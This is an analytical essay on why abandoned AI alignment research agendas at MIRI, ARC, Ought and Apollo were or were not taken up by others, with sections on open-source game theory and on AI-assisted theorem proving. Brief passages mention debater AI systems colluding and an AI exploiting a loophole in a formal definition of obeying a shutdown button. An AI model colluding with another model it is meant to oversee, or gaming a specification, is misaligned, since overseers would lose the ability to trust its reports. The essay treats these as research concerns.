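**Funders.** If funding explains which directions were taken up, requests for research should be followed by papers on the subject. The UK AI Security Institute's grants to Vanessa Kosoy and ARC fit this, but they began after both lines of work had been under way for years, so they can explain why the work grew but not why it survived. Before December 2024, a large philanthropist had commissioned Apollo to draft a program of support for mechanistic interpretability, and by June 2025 the team was at an investor-backed company. Even inside companies, money may influence researchers' choices less than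 one expects. Arb Research quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman saying of researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on".

**Publication.** The directions on MIRI's list divide fairly neatly by whether academics can publish on them. University groups work on off-switch games, learning theory and cooperation between programs, which belong to fields with conferences and professors. Tiling and updateless decisions don't belong to such fields, and a handful of independent researchers do most of the work on them. However, the census favors publishable work, so a direction that academics can't publish on would look dormant there even if people were busy with it. Publication would therefore seem to explain the pattern even if it didn't.

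### What happens to a field when its leader dies

The nearest careful study of the problem comes from medicine and biology. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, identified 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. An algorithm that groups papers by their wording and keywords gave them 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had been active. They matched these with 31,142 subfields whose leading scientists had not died, and compared the two groups:

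effect of a death = change in the subfields that lost a leader − change in the matched subfields

Collaborators here are people who had ever written a paper with the dead scientist. Their papers fell by 20.7 percent, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. If a subfield would otherwise have produced 100 papers, 11 of them by collaborators, then after the death collaborators write about 9 and outsiders about 97. The total rises by roughly 5 percent, which could be due to chance. The effects grow over time, and after five years outsiders have fully made up for the drop in collaborators' papers.

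The outsiders drew on different literature, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used grants or journals to keep others out. Instead, outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a star in person. Fewer outsiders entered where a star's remaining collaborators were tightly connected or controlled funding.

Some of this resembles what happened to ELK and factored cognition, where outsiders used other methods and changed the question, and the original staff contributed little. In contrast, the original researchers continued the work on tiling and parameter decomposition, which is unsurprising because researchers can keep working on a problem after they change employers.

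Other differences are stronger reasons for caution. A scientist's death, especially a sudden one, has little to do with whether the field is promising, but an organization often leaves because it has lost faith in the work, and outsiders can see that. Life scientists also had a large public funder and thousands of trained colleagues nearby. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields organized differently, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small. Agent foundations is much closer to pure mathematics than to medicine.

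Some papers, known as "sleeping beauties", go unnoticed for years and then become important. In 2015 Qing Ke and colleagues looked for them among 22 million papers from more than a century. They found that late recognition was fairly common, with no sharp line between these papers and ordinary ones, and that many sleeping beauties eventually gained attention in a field other than their own.

The possibility of late uptake is mildly encouraging for MIRI's theorems, which are public and won't go out of date. It doesn't help with results that were never written up, such as MIRI's private research after 2017 or Greenblatt's work on "is" and "was". Late uptake is also a poor outcome for research with a deadline, since logical induction won't help anyone align the systems of the 2030s if it doesn't prove useful until 2050.

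### Whether the successors would have appeared anyway

Azoulay and colleagues could estimate what would have happened without a scientist's death because they had matched subfields for comparison. AI safety is small and growing fast, and it has no similar match, so the same method can't estimate how the field would have developed if Ought had never run an experiment.

Starting dates are a rough guide to whether a departure caused others to take up a direction. Research on debate began before the departures, as did Kosoy's and John Wentworth's agendas, so none of them needed a departure to get started. Citations are weaker evidence than they seem, because a researcher can use ARC's name for a problem they would have studied anyway under another name.

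The best-documented influence is MIRI's on a November 2026 paper, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, by Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues. The paper studies the same kind of programs as Caspar Oesterheld's group, ones that read each other's code, but its programs search for proofs instead of simulating each other. It traces the field to Moshe Tennenholtz, who wrote about it in 2004, before MIRI had worked on the subject. His example, CliqueBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so two programs that behave identically but differ by one character would defect against each other.

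Duclaux and colleagues also build on a 2014 paper by Mihály Bárász, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff, Paul Christiano and others. A later program that uses proofs, DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), cooperates with any opponent that it can prove will cooperate with it, however that opponent's code is written. Two copies of DupocBot can each prove that the other will cooperate if they may search for long enough proofs, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's.

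Game theorists would have studied programs that read each other's code even without MIRI. But the branch that uses proofs came out of MIRI's interest in Löb's theorem, and there is no sign that anyone else was about to start it, so the early papers probably sped up its development.

Researchers had trained probes for years before ARC's 2021 report, so ARC mostly contributed to that work by describing the problem. Ought's influence is harder to find outside OpenAI's book project.

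Shlegeris is modest about Redwood's influence. In December 2021 Redwood ran a three-week machine learning course for about 40 people. Perhaps most of them now work on AI safety, but he says that "we were not counterfactual for a lot of those people", meaning that many would have done so without Redwood. Redwood's interpretability research had itself begun after Anthropic shared unpublished results with it. Apollo's influence is hardly in doubt, because the people who continued its abandoned research used to work there.

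### Whether AI systems can revive dormant theory

MIRI's leaders gave up on agent foundations because it would take too long. Systems that prove hard theorems in hours could change that judgment. Willison (2026) noted in August that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved, for less than $2,000 each, ten problems in mathematics and computer science that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI didn't give the number of failures, but if only one attempt in 20 had worked, each solution would still have cost about $40,000, less than a year's salary for most researchers.

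Neglected problems may have easy solutions that nobody has found. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that experts and students may avoid a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, and he expects language models to keep finding easy solutions to some of these problems. Few people have ever tried MIRI's problems, so some may be easier than they look.

In 2022, Andrew Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues settled the question in 2026, using generative AI tools in their work. They also wrote the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Where a result depends on an unsolved question about proof length, the theorem includes that condition.

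They then studied a new case, in which each program has only partial information about its opponent, because in practice one AI system rarely has another's full code. In their experiments, the more the programs knew about each other, the more they cooperated. This is a problem for debate, where cooperation between the two debaters would be collusion, so limiting what such systems know about each other might make them better overseers.

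The usual reply is that proofs were never the main difficulty. The essay *Agent foundations* describes the subject as neither ordinary mathematics, where a theorem need not correspond to anything real, nor ordinary science. According to Anthropic (2026), the mathematicians behind First Proof, a test of AI systems on research problems, hold that most modern research is working out what the question is. Even Paul Erdős's famous problems needed this kind of work. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a website of them, had to decide what the ambiguous ones should mean, according to Quanta Magazine.

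*Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss*, a November 2026 mathematics paper unrelated to AI safety, details how AI agents and its human author divided the work. The agents found the constructions and proofs, drafted the text, wrote the Lean code and reviewed one another's work. The human author chose the questions, selected among the results, edited the main text and checked that the main Lean definitions and statements were right.

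The dormant questions differ a great deal in how much of that human part is finished.

| Dormant question | How precisely people have stated it |
|---|---|
| A faster version of logical induction | The criterion is exact, but "practical speed" is not |
| How long logical induction's good behavior takes to appear | No general method can calculate it, so someone must choose special cases |
| The five-and-ten problem | The failure is exact, but the correct way to reason is not |
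| The worst-case reporter | ARC has a clear example and no formal definition of an honest answer |
| Ought's textbook exercise | It calls for an experiment, so there is nothing to prove |

Proofs that are easy to produce could still help researchers state a question. A researcher can write down a candidate definition, have a model look for a counterexample, and revise the definition the same afternoon. ARC's builder and breaker did much the same by hand. But Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the statement as written. If a definition of "obeys the shutdown button" has a loophole, an AI system may well find a proof that exploits it, and the resulting theorem will be correct but won't establish what the researcher intended. Someone who understands the original worry has to notice this, and for tiling very few people do.

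Ought's question may be the easiest to revive. A researcher could give each of many model calls a few pages of an unfamiliar textbook and test whether they can together solve an exercise from the middle of it. The main obstacle is finding a textbook whose ideas the model didn't already learn in training.
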